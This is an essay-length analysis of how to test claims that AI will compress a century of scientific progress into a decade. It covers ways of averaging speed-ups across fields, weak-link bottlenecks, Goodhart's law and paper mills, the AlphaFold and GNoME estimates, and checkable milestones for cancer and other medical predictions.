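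Construction and regulation can hold back working technologies in fields other than medicine. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples, and contrasts them with drugs, which doctors generally use once they are available. The cases Hanney and colleagues studied fit this contrast. Both drugs in their study came into use as soon as there was a national policy, while talking therapy for depression took another ten years. Smoking bans came 39 years after the first evidence on passive smoking, and 19 of those years fell between the first review of the evidence and the first policy statement.

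In software, the delay between discovery and use can almost disappear. The AI-assisted improvements to the nanoGPT speedrun and the Stockfish chess program were in use as soon as developers added them to the code. In experimental science, delays may be getting longer. The growing backlog of untested hypotheses in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues would lengthen the wait between having an idea and learning whether it is true.

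## Combining fields that speed up by different amounts

AI is unlikely to speed up every field equally. In 2026 people found software flaws much faster than before, while progress in algorithms showed no clear change. To judge science as a whole, someone has to choose a weight for each field and a rule for averaging them. If only some fields speed up at least tenfold, these choices can determine whether the average reaches tenfold. They don't affect that result if every field speeds up that much or if none does.

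### Three averages

Suppose two fields have equal weight, and one progresses at 30 times its old pace while the other has not sped up. The arithmetic mean, which adds the two speed-ups and halves the sum, is 15.5. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 5.5. The harmonic mean averages the time each field needs to make what used to be a year's progress. That average is about half a year, so the combined speed-up is 1.9. Only the arithmetic mean would support a claim that the two fields together sped up tenfold.

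| Rule | Combined speed-up | What it assumes | Weight the fast field needs for a tenfold total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.5 | Extra progress in one field fully makes up for missing progress in another | 31% |
| Geometric mean | 5.5 | Doubling one field's pace makes up for halving the other's | 68% |
| Harmonic mean | 1.9 | Fast fields can make up for slow ones only a little | 93% |
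| Minimum | 1 | Fast fields can't make up for slow ones at all | 100% |

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a formula that covers all four rules:

mean = (*w*₁ × *x*₁^θ + *w*₂ × *x*₂^θ)^(1/θ)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the speed-ups, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when θ is 1 and the harmonic mean when θ is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as θ approaches 0, and the smaller of the two speed-ups as θ approaches −∞. With equal weights and θ at −1, if one field doesn't speed up at all, the total stays below 2 no matter how much the other does. Economists often describe the choice of θ by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − θ), which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. It is 1 for the geometric mean and 0.5 for the harmonic mean.

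Computer engineers face a similar problem when they test a machine on several programs. According to the University of Utah's *Metrics to Evaluate Performance*, the arithmetic mean of speeds suits a test that gives each program equal time, and the harmonic mean suits one that gives each program equal work. In ten years, the two fields would make 300 and 10 years of progress, or 310 in total instead of 20. The arithmetic mean gives this overall speedup. The harmonic mean applies if one team has to complete a century of progress in each field, one after the other, which would take 103 years instead of 200. If two teams worked side by side, the slow field would still take 100 years.

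In MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, all the developments of the next century arrive within ten years. Taken literally, this requires the minimum speed-up across fields to be at least tenfold, but their argument for why it could happen uses an average.

The geometric mean doesn't match any real workload, as the Utah lecture points out, but it gives consistent comparisons. Suppose biology moved ten times as fast in the 2030s as in the 1990s, and physics a tenth as fast. With the arithmetic mean, each decade comes out 5.05 times as fast as the other when the other is the baseline. *Choosing the Right Mean* gives the same example for two computers. The geometric mean rates the two decades as equal.

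### Choosing the weights

Mathematicians need few laboratories, so mathematics would get a small weight if fields were weighted by research spending. Suppose its weight were 2% and every other field kept its old pace. A 30-fold speed-up in mathematics would then raise the arithmetic mean to only 1.6, and raising it to ten would take a 451-fold speed-up.

Weighting fields by their number of researchers would be fairer to fields where research costs little, but it would treat a field as important because many people work in it. Weighting by citations would favour fields whose authors write long reference lists. Weighting by economic value, as total factor productivity (TFP) does automatically, would give medicine far more weight than particle physics. Experts could judge importance directly, but they might favour their own fields or whichever field had just made headlines.

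AI could also change the weights. If it took over most of mathematics, the number of mathematicians might fall while spending on computing for mathematics rose. Mathematics would then get less weight if fields were weighted by number of researchers, but more if they were weighted by spending.

### Weights from the start or from the end

Statisticians who compile price indexes have long dealt with changing weights. When a product becomes cheap and plentiful, its weight at the old prices can be very different from its weight at the new ones. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the example of computers, whose share of business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously.

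Suppose that before AI, a year of progress is worth the same in both fields. By the end, progress in the fast field is so plentiful that an extra year of it is worth only a hundredth as much as a year in the slow one. Total progress per year rises 15.5-fold (from 1 + 1 to 30 + 1) if weighted by the starting values, but only 1.3-fold (from 0.01 + 1 to 0.3 + 1) if weighted by the final values.

Two standard formulas offer a compromise. Irving Fisher's takes the geometric mean of the two totals:

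√(15.5 × 1.29) = 4.5

Leo Törnqvist's formula takes a geometric mean of the speed-ups, weighting each field by the average of its starting and final shares of total value. The fast field's share falls from 50% to 23%, an average of 36.5%, so the result is 30^0.365, or 3.5. The two formulas nearly agree when changes are small, but they differ here because the change is so large. For this reason, statisticians usually calculate such an index year by year and multiply the results.

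Either formula would need a value for each field's progress every year. Unlike steel or haircuts, a year of progress in mathematics has no market price. Research budgets are a poor substitute because they show what research costs, not what its results are worth. A panel could instead say each year how much progress in mathematics it would give up for one more year of progress in medicine. The total would then depend on the panel's opinions, but those opinions would be on record.

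### Can fast fields carry the total?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields do not limit overall progress. They write that a decade could bring a century's worth of progress even if medicine and high-energy particle physics made none, as long as there was enough in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy fields such as computational biology. This conclusion requires averaging the speed-ups with the arithmetic mean, because a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero. The other fields would have to progress 12.5 times as fast on average if the stalled fields had a fifth of the weight, and 20 times as fast if the stalled fields had half.

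The argument holds for productivity at any one moment, because TFP growth is roughly a weighted average across industries. But MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that those averages can't simply be added up over time, because fast-improving industries may shrink as a share of spending. In another footnote, they give the example of agriculture, a major employer in 1900 that now produces less than 1% of American GDP.

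The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply it to AI and conclude that growth may be limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". They call the slow parts weak links.

The effect can be large enough to change the verdict. Imagine that half the economy's productivity growth rises 30-fold, from 1.25% to 37.5% a year, while the other half keeps its old pace or stops improving. With continuous growth, the productivity of the whole after ten years is

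(½ × *A*₁^(−ρ) + ½ × *A*₂^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ)

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the productivity levels of the two halves, starting from 1. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between their products, ρ is 1 − σ when workers and equipment can move freely between the halves, and (1 − σ)/σ when they can't move at all. The table converts the results into years of growth at 1.25%.

| How the halves combine | Slow half keeps its old pace | Slow half stops improving |
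|---|---|---|
| Each keeps half of all spending | 155 years | 150 years |
| Elasticity of 0.5, free movement | 97 years | 88 years |
| Elasticity of 0.3, free movement | 81 years | 71 years |
| Elasticity of 0.3, no movement | 34 years | 24 years |

The half that doesn't speed up still produces as much as before, so the total doesn't fall to zero. But the decade brings a full century of progress only if spending doesn't shift towards the slow half.

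The result supports MacAskill and Moorhouse more if less of the economy stalls. With a fifth of the economy stalled (slightly more than health care's share of American GDP) and an elasticity of 0.3, the decade would bring 155 years of progress if workers could move freely and 55 if they couldn't. So their argument could still hold if medicine stalled, provided that workers could move and productivity in everything else grew by 37.5% a year. *GATE* (2025), a paper that models how AI automation would affect the economy, assumes free movement by default but acknowledges that this may make the predicted pace too fast.

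MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that slow fields would stall. AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones far more carefully. People could move from thinking to running experiments, and robots could later take over the experiments. If AI speeds up the slow fields too, the averaging rule matters less.

### How strong are the weak links?

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

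(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so making its tasks infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Doing the same for cognitive labour would raise output by 50% at that elasticity, matching Charles Jones's productivity calculation, but by less than 20% at 0.3, the value they prefer. They base that value on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which don't measure how easily progress in one science makes up for a lack of progress in another.

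Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth since then. This suggests that using machines for new tasks matters more than improving them at old ones. But Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate when tasks became automated, and if tasks were actually automated at half the estimated rate, their evidence that machines improved much faster than people nearly disappears.

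Weak links can also occur within a field. Benjamin Jones reports a study that measured how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the typical field, θ was about −1, the value for the harmonic mean. Jones also models how much a field could speed up if AI were infinitely good at the tasks it took over. If machines accounted for a third of research spending beforehand, the maximum speed-up would be 225 times if AI took over 90% of human research tasks, and four times if it took over 25%.

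Averaging the two fields brings in weak links a second time, which Jones calls "double averaging down". If one field has sped up 225-fold and the other fourfold, and both have equal weight, the arithmetic mean is 114.5, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 7.9. A claim of a tenfold speedup could therefore fail by the harmonic mean.

*Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on how progress in different areas combines. It examines 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007 and finds that productivity grew more slowly in industries whose suppliers improved at uneven rates. Car makers, for example, could not build a good electric car with better software while batteries lagged behind. Where the variance in suppliers' productivity growth was twice as high, an industry's own productivity grew about 0.9 percentage points a year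 more slowly. Pharmaceutical preparation was among the leading bottlenecks.

Companies also patented less when progress was uneven across the technologies they cited, so uneven progress may slow invention as well as production. These findings are correlations that a shared shock might explain, but the results were similar when Acemoglu and colleagues used foreign technological trends to reduce that risk. *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* objects that the original paper does not address important changes in productivity growth since the Second World War, including the speed-up of the mid-1990s.

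Others accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them quickly. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and so predicts in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that the economy will grow at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), replies that growth will not accelerate until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

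How much this matters depends on what "progress" means. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds the same knowledge whether or not cancer research has stalled, so the arithmetic mean is reasonable for totalling discoveries. It is much less suitable for measuring what people gain from science, because a cancer patient can't use a theorem in place of a drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore works better for their broad definition of progress than for the TFP in their model, which weak links can hold back.

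### A table without a total

One could avoid both choices by publishing a table of each field's speed-up. Benjamin Jones recommends estimating AI's effect field by field, because the share of tasks it can take over and the strength of the bottlenecks differ so much between fields. A table also wouldn't require weighing progress on one topic against progress on another, and Dellsén doubts that there is a correct way to do that. Readers could see that mathematics had sped up 30-fold and drug development hardly at all, which an average of 15.5 would hide.

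But when some fields sped up much more than others, nobody could say whether a claim about "science" had come true, since supporters could cite mathematics while critics cited medicine. The choice of rows would also implicitly weight the fields. If the table split mathematics into ten branches and listed medicine once, most rows might show a large speed-up even if only mathematics had sped up.

A table could give the share of science that had sped up at least tenfold. For example, if the fields that had sped up that much accounted for 40% of research spending before AI, the share would be 40%. Someone would still have to set the list of fields and their weights in advance, but this method needs no assumption about whether progress in one field can replace progress in another.

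## Guarding the measure against mass-produced output

Publishing a list of fields and weights in advance also lets researchers and AI companies see what will count. If papers, patents or predictions count, they can produce more of those without adding much knowledge. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Marilyn Strathern's version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this later rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Strathern.

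### How measures fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start with the simplest case:

measure = goal + noise

Choosing the highest scores selects partly for merit and partly for errors that happen to raise a score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which doesn't yield the best players.

Mass production can inflate the count of accepted findings even if nobody cheats. Suppose a field produces 1,000 candidate findings a year, of which 100 are right. Reviewers accept 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, so they accept 99 findings, 90 of them right. AI then raises the number of candidates to 100,000 a year, but only 200 are right. Accepting right and wrong findings at the same rates as before, reviewers now accept 1,178, of which 180 are right. The count has risen nearly twelvefold,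 which could look like a century of progress in a decade, but the number of correct findings accepted has only doubled.

The harm from noise depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when very large errors are common enough, pushing for ever higher scores can become useless or even harmful.

A measure can also fail when people use it outside the conditions where it used to work. Polished prose was once a rough sign of careful research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed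 the same reversal. Publication is an imperfect sign of quality, but an editor who still trusted polished prose would now favour the weaker AI-assisted papers.

Finally, people can game a measure. Faking a paper used to take effort, which limited how many fakes anyone could sell, but AI removes much of that limit.

### Papers

Businesses known as paper mills sell mass-produced or fabricated papers to people who need publications for their careers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues, in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), gathered 32,786 suspected examples. The number of suspected fakes doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of papers doubles every 15. At those rates, after a decade there would be about 100 times as many suspected fakes and 1.6 times as many papers overall.

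All the known fakes together equal only 0.6% of the articles published in 2020 alone. But experts believe they have missed most fakes, and some publishers report that up to one in seven submissions probably comes from a paper mill. Better detection may explain part of the growth in known fakes.

Journals retract too few fake papers for retractions alone to correct a count. They had retracted only 29% of the suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could trace, and the team expects the final share to be about a quarter. Any discount for fakes would also have to vary by field. About 0.1% of papers on CRISPR are retracted, compared with up to 4% of those on cancer and microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes).

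Honest authors also publish more with AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found that output rose among users of language models. In biology and the social sciences, the rise was largest, at nearly 90%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language. This suggests that much of the increase comes from faster writing, which helps those authors but does not bring a matching increase in discoveries.

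Some papers now follow a template. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined studies that use a large US health survey to link one condition to one possible cause. Journals published about four of these a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in 2024 by early October. The survey has so many variables that many apparent links will arise by chance alone.

Archives have responded with new rules:

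- In late 2025, arXiv stopped taking review and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, as The Decoder reported.
- SocArXiv, an archive for social science, turned away papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators (Cohen (2026) is its director).
- In 2026 arXiv decided to ban authors whose papers contain mistakes left by a language model. Its scientific director, whom the blog Economist Writing Every Day quotes, said the aim was largely to stop bad actors from trying again and again. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports doubts that staff can enforce such rules at scale.

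*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes arXiv's October limit of two submissions a month as a stopgap. September's record number of papers had generated almost 9,000 support requests. A rejected paper still counts toward the limit, according to 闻乐 (2026). The limit applies to the person who submits, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Conferences have tried charging fees, such as the $100 that IJCAI, an AI conference, asked for a 2026 submission if any of its authors had also submitted another paper. All these rules can also keep out good work.

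### Patents

Patents are harder to mass-produce because each application costs money. The US patent office charges a large company about $2,000 to file and examine one, before any legal fees. AI can cut the cost of drafting but not the fee. The office generally doesn't ask applicants whether they used AI, so its records can't show how many applications were written with AI.

US patent law also limits which machine inventions can enter the count. In 2022 an appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor, ruling against Stephen Thaler, who had named an AI system as the inventor on two applications. In November 2025 the patent office told examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and to ask whether a person conceived the invention. If AI conceives an invention entirely on its own, nobody can patent it in the United States, so a patent count would miss it unless the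 applicant exaggerated a person's contribution.

Machine-written text can lower the count as well. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben started All Prior Art, a project that published automatic recombinations of old patents so that nobody could later patent the obvious ones. An earlier description blocks a patent only if a skilled reader could make the invention from it, so random combinations rarely block one. Descriptions by a capable AI might, and a company could publish millions of them to obstruct its rivals.

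Weighting patents by quality only partly guards against mass-produced output. The text-based measure of Kelly and colleagues, for example, gives a patent a higher score when later patents resemble it, so a company could raise its own patent's score by filing hundreds of near-copies over the next ten years.

### Predictions converted into years

According to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has described AlphaFold's output as a billion years of PhD time done in one year. The figure fits a rule of thumb that one protein structure takes a doctoral student about five years. At that rate, AlphaFold's 200 million structures would take a billion years.

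MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the same output at 300 billion research hours, or about 150 million working years of 2,000 hours each. That is 1,500 hours per structure, compared with 10,000 under the rule of thumb, which explains the nearly sevenfold gap. Their other figure for AlphaFold, 80 calendar years, depends on how fast laboratories would have grown. In 2023 the public archive held about 200,000 measured structures and was gaining roughly 14,000 a year. Reaching 200 million would take 14,000 years at that constant pace, but 80 years if the archive grew by 9% a year.

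Fitting 150 million working years into 80 calendar years would take 1.9 million people working full-time, nearly a fifth of the world's researchers. No one would have paid for that, because most of the proteins were not worth years of anyone's time. Such conversions assume that people would have made every item by hand, that each would have taken as much work as a typical one, and that a prediction is as good as a measurement. In 2022 the institute that hosts the AlphaFold database rated about 35% of the database's predictions highly accurate. Counting only those would cut the billion years to 350 million.

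In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that another system, GNoME, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, and called this nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. It also said that computational searches had found 28,000 stable materials in the previous decade. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take about 790 years, but choosing other numbers to compare gives very different answers.

| Crystals that count | Number | Pace for comparison | Years of work |
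|---|---|---|---|
| All those GNoME predicted | 2.2 million | 2,800 a year, by computer | 786 |
| Those it rated most stable | 380,000 | 2,800 a year, by computer | 136 |
| Those that laboratories had made | 736 | About 180 a year, by experiment | 4 |

The experimental pace is based on the roughly 20,000 stable crystals that laboratories had identified over about 110 years. Even the last row overstates GNoME's contribution, because other researchers made the 736 crystals independently.

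In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's stable crystals and found little evidence that any were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were minor variations on known compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling compounds "materials" when they had no demonstrated use.

Making a predicted crystal does not prove that it is new either. A robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory's data and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than in the predictions.

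Time saved on one task is also a poor guide to time saved on a whole research project. The AI system Kosmos supposedly does six months of research in a day, a figure based on its early users' estimates. Blekhman points out that if reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to count only results that someone has verified. This is easy in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, but slow and expensive in biology, so the count would make mathematics seem to progress faster by comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a recurring gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test. AI could not yet close this gap by doing the checking. The best models of 2025 scored below 20% on one test of reproducing whole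 astrophysics papers, though newer models may do better.

Checking a random sample costs much less. Suppose auditors repeat the work behind 200 of the 1,178 accepted findings in the example, and 31 hold up. They could then estimate that between about 120 and 240 of all the findings are right. A tenfold speed-up would need 900 correct findings, so 200 checks would be enough to reject it. The auditors must draw the sample after publication, or authors will take care only over the papers they expect someone to check. In some fields, 200 replications would still cost more than anyone would pay.

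Another option is to keep some of the indicators secret. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that people cannot game a measure they don't know about, but that secrecy wears off as they work out what evaluators reward. Choosing the measure afterwards also prevents gaming, but it invites suspicion that the judges picked whatever suited them. That is a serious fault in a test of a compression claim, because supporters and critics both have reasons to change the criteria. A lottery avoids the problem. The organisers could publish twenty indicators now, along with the rule for drawing five of them at random when the decade ends, so that nobody could know in advance which five to inflate. However, the draw might leave out the most informative indicators.

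Using several measures helps only if the same trick can't manipulate them all. Manheim gives the example of a school that adds tests in more subjects, which doesn't help if students cheat on tests. Similarly, a paper mill can sell papers, citations and journal placements. It would be much harder to manipulate the number of papers, the results of drug trials and the price of solar panels together. But measures that are hard to manipulate together may also diverge when nobody has manipulated them, and then someone has to decide how to combine them.

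Weighting a result by its later use makes faking it less worthwhile, since few people will build a product on a crystal that doesn't exist. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which had produced a tool that doctors could use. Counting usable tools instead of papers would have given this work no credit. The drawback is that a result can take decades to be used. The measure should also count only use by someone who would notice a failure, because AI systems could cite one another's results without limit.

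Before adopting a measure, its designers could try to cheat it, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. They could give a team of AI agents a month to raise the score as far as possible without doing any science. If the team succeeded, the designers would know what to fix.

### When the large numbers are real

Guarding against mass-produced output can lead a measure to undervalue good work. AlphaFold's creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AlphaFold paper does not score as disruptive on the disruption index. A rule that discounted results for being produced in bulk would also undervalue the protein structures AlphaFold predicted, many of which are as good as measurements.

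A low success rate can still leave a lot of real progress. If chemists could make just 1% of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals, and those proved to be new, they would have 3,800 new compounds, which laboratories working at their historical pace would have needed about 21 years to find. Even Cheetham and Seshadri, who had not found any strikingly novel compounds in the list, expected it to contain some. Testing a random sample of the list would give a better estimate than accepting or dismissing the 800-year figure.

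## Writing the biomedical claim as milestones that can be checked

Cures are harder to mass-produce than papers or predicted crystals, so a test based on patients' health is harder to inflate. Amodei's 2024 essay lists the medical outcomes that a compressed century would bring, so its compression claim is the easiest to test this way. But Amodei wrote the list to show how radical the change could be, and warns that its details will almost certainly prove wrong. Only the items on cancer and lifespan include a numerical target, and no item specifies a data source.

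| Predicted outcome | What someone could count | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Deaths from the leading infections | Whether treatments must exist or also reach patients |
| Elimination of most cancer | Cancer deaths and new cases | Whether "most" means over half or 95% |
| Prevention of most genetic disease, and cures for people who have it | Affected births; patients cured | Whether "most" refers to diseases or patients |
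| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | New cases at each age | What share of cases |
| Better treatment of most other ailments | Death rates from heart disease, diabetes and others | How much better |
| Control over weight, appearance and reproduction | People who reach and keep a chosen weight | Almost everything |
| A lifespan of 150 | Death rates at older ages | Whose lifespan |
| Cures for most mental illness | Patients still well a year after treatment ends | Whether lifelong treatment counts as a cure |

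### The parts of a resolution criterion

A resolution criterion specifies in advance which evidence settles a prediction, and how. It needs eight parts, shown here for cancer deaths.

| Part | Choice for cancer deaths |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Cancer deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age |
| Population | Everyone living in the United States |
| Data source | Final death records from the National Center for Health Statistics |
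| Threshold | At least 78% below the rate in the start year |
| Start event | A named panel declares that powerful AI exists |
| Deadline | The end of the tenth calendar year after the declaration |
| Judge | Three cancer statisticians, chosen in advance, who decide by majority |
| Ambiguous cases | If officials redefine a cancer death, the judges apply the old definition. If a pandemic distorts the final year, they use the next normal one |

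The age adjustment matters because cancer is more common in older people. In 2023 the US cancer death rate fell by 1.5%, but 4,981 more people died of cancer than in 2022 because the population had grown and aged (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026, *Cancer statistics, 2026*).

### The cancer calculation

Amodei argues that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades, so human scientists are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. After a hundred years at that pace, the share of today's rate that remains is

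0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

which is an 87% reduction. To fit it into ten years, the rate would have to fall by 18% every year. But Amodei also thinks that a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, that would take ln(0.05)/ln(0.98), or about 148 years. The 95% figure therefore goes well beyond a century of progress, and reaching it in a decade would take a 26% fall every year.

The 2% is also too high. Siegel and colleagues put the US decline at 1.0% a year from 1991 to 2001 and 1.5% a year from 2001 to 2023. According to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026), the total fall since the 1991 peak is 34%. That averages 1.3% a year. The National Cancer Institute reports 1.7% a year for men and 1.3% for women from 2018 to 2022. Lung cancer deaths have fallen much faster, by about 4% a year since 2013, but partly because fewer people smoke.

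*The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025) forecasts that the age-adjusted cancer death rate worldwide will fall by only 5.6% between 2024 and 2050. The table extrapolates each pace of change over a century.

| Baseline | Yearly fall | Fall after a century | Years to reach 95% | Yearly fall needed to fit the century into a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's figure | 2% | 87% | 148 | 18% |
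| United States, 2001–2023 | 1.5% | 78% | 198 | 14% |
| United States, 1991–2023 | 1.3% | 73% | 231 | 12% |
| World, forecast for 2024–2050 | 0.2% | 20% | 1,350 | 2.2% |

A compressed century of progress worldwide would thus require the death rate to fall only slightly faster each year than Amodei believes it already does in the United States. Poorer countries could achieve much of that fall by catching up, so the American death rate is a better test of new science. The world forecast is also very uncertain, ranging from a 12.8% fall by 2050 to a 4.6% rise. If the rate were going to rise without AI, compressing a century of that trend would mean more deaths.

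New cases need a separate prediction. Amodei expects them to fall by 95% too, but the rate of new cases has been stable among American men since about 2014, and it rose by 0.3% a year among women from 2003 to 2021. A fall can't be expressed as years of baseline progress when the baseline isn't falling, so this prediction needs a percentage as its threshold.

Changes in testing and classification can also affect the number of new cases recorded. The rate of new prostate cancers fell by almost 40% between 2007 and 2014, when official advice turned against routine screening. Stomach cancer appeared to rise among women, probably because doctors had begun to classify all tumours of one rare type as malignant. Earlier detection can also raise survival rates without extending lives. If doctors find a tumour three years earlier but the patient dies on the same day as they otherwise would have, the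 patient is more likely to count as a five-year survivor. For this reason, the American Cancer Society considers death rates the best measure of progress.

### Three predictions in full

Because treatments can take years to reach patients, each item needs one prediction about a proven treatment and another about its effect on a population. The six predictions below use the same start event, deadline and panel as the cancer example, with specialists in each disease as judges. If the judges cannot agree whether a borderline case meets a threshold, it does not count.

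| Prediction | Indicator and population | Data source | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: treatment | Deaths within three years among trial patients whose cancer has spread | Randomised trials that led to US approval | 80% fewer than with the best care of the start year, for cancers that caused half of US cancer deaths that year |
| Cancer: population | Age-adjusted US cancer death rate | Final US death records | 78% below the start year |
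| Infection: treatment | The 20 natural infections that killed the most people worldwide in the start year | Randomised trials that led to approval in the US or EU | For at least 18, a vaccine that prevents 90% of cases or a drug that cures 95% |
| Infection: population | Worldwide deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | World Health Organization estimates | 79% below the start year |
| Alzheimer's: treatment | New diagnoses within three years among trial participants with early biological signs but no symptoms | Randomised trials that led to US approval | 80% fewer than with a placebo |
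| Alzheimer's: population | New dementia cases per 1,000 Americans aged 75 to 84 | The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey | 50% below the start year |

Treatments for five cancers (lung, colorectal, pancreatic, breast and prostate) would almost meet the cancer treatment threshold, because those five cause just under half of US cancer deaths. The Alzheimer's prediction counts new cases because Amodei expects prevention but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse, and even perfect prevention would reduce the total number of patients only slowly. The population version covers all dementia, so that doctors can't meet it by diagnosing Alzheimer's patients with another form of dementia. Its threshold is lower because Alzheimer's is not the only cause of dementia.

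None of the predictions requires AI to have discovered the treatment. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, shows how hard that would be to judge. The panel includes experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. When asked about sales of "AI-discovered" drugs, some panelists assumed that any help from machine learning counted, while others asked whether decades-old statistical methods did. A compression claim is about how much progress will follow powerful AI, so it can be tested against a baseline without tracing each drug's origin.

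The infection threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a later survey of the same panel. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050, a fall of 1.5% a year. At that rate, deaths would fall 79% over a century. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. The treatment prediction could therefore come true even if the population prediction did not.

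### Deciding when the clock starts

The start event is the hardest part to write. A panel could vote every six months on each condition in Amodei's definition of powerful AI and set the start date when two thirds of its members agreed that AI met them all. The panel should not be able to backdate it, because members who had seen the results could pick the date that suited them.

An error in the start date can change the verdict. Suppose the US cancer death rate falls by 1.5% a year until powerful AI arrives, then by 14% a year. If the panel starts the ten-year count when powerful AI arrives, it will measure a 78% fall, equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate. If it starts five years too early, it will measure a 56% fall, equal to only 55 years.

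Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has already tried a clock of this kind. Its *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about what the world will look like five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. One does not close until 2086. The wait could be long. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, panelists forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. A ten-year test starting then would end around 2060. A second set of predictions with fixed dates would give an earlier answer, and Amodei's 2026 forecast already supplies a deadline of late 2036.

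The rules for judges must be equally exact. In its first survey, LEAP asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average expert answered 23%, which the report presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. If every expert were sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. A criterion should ask the judges a yes-or-no question and state how many votes decide it.

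### Waiting for the data

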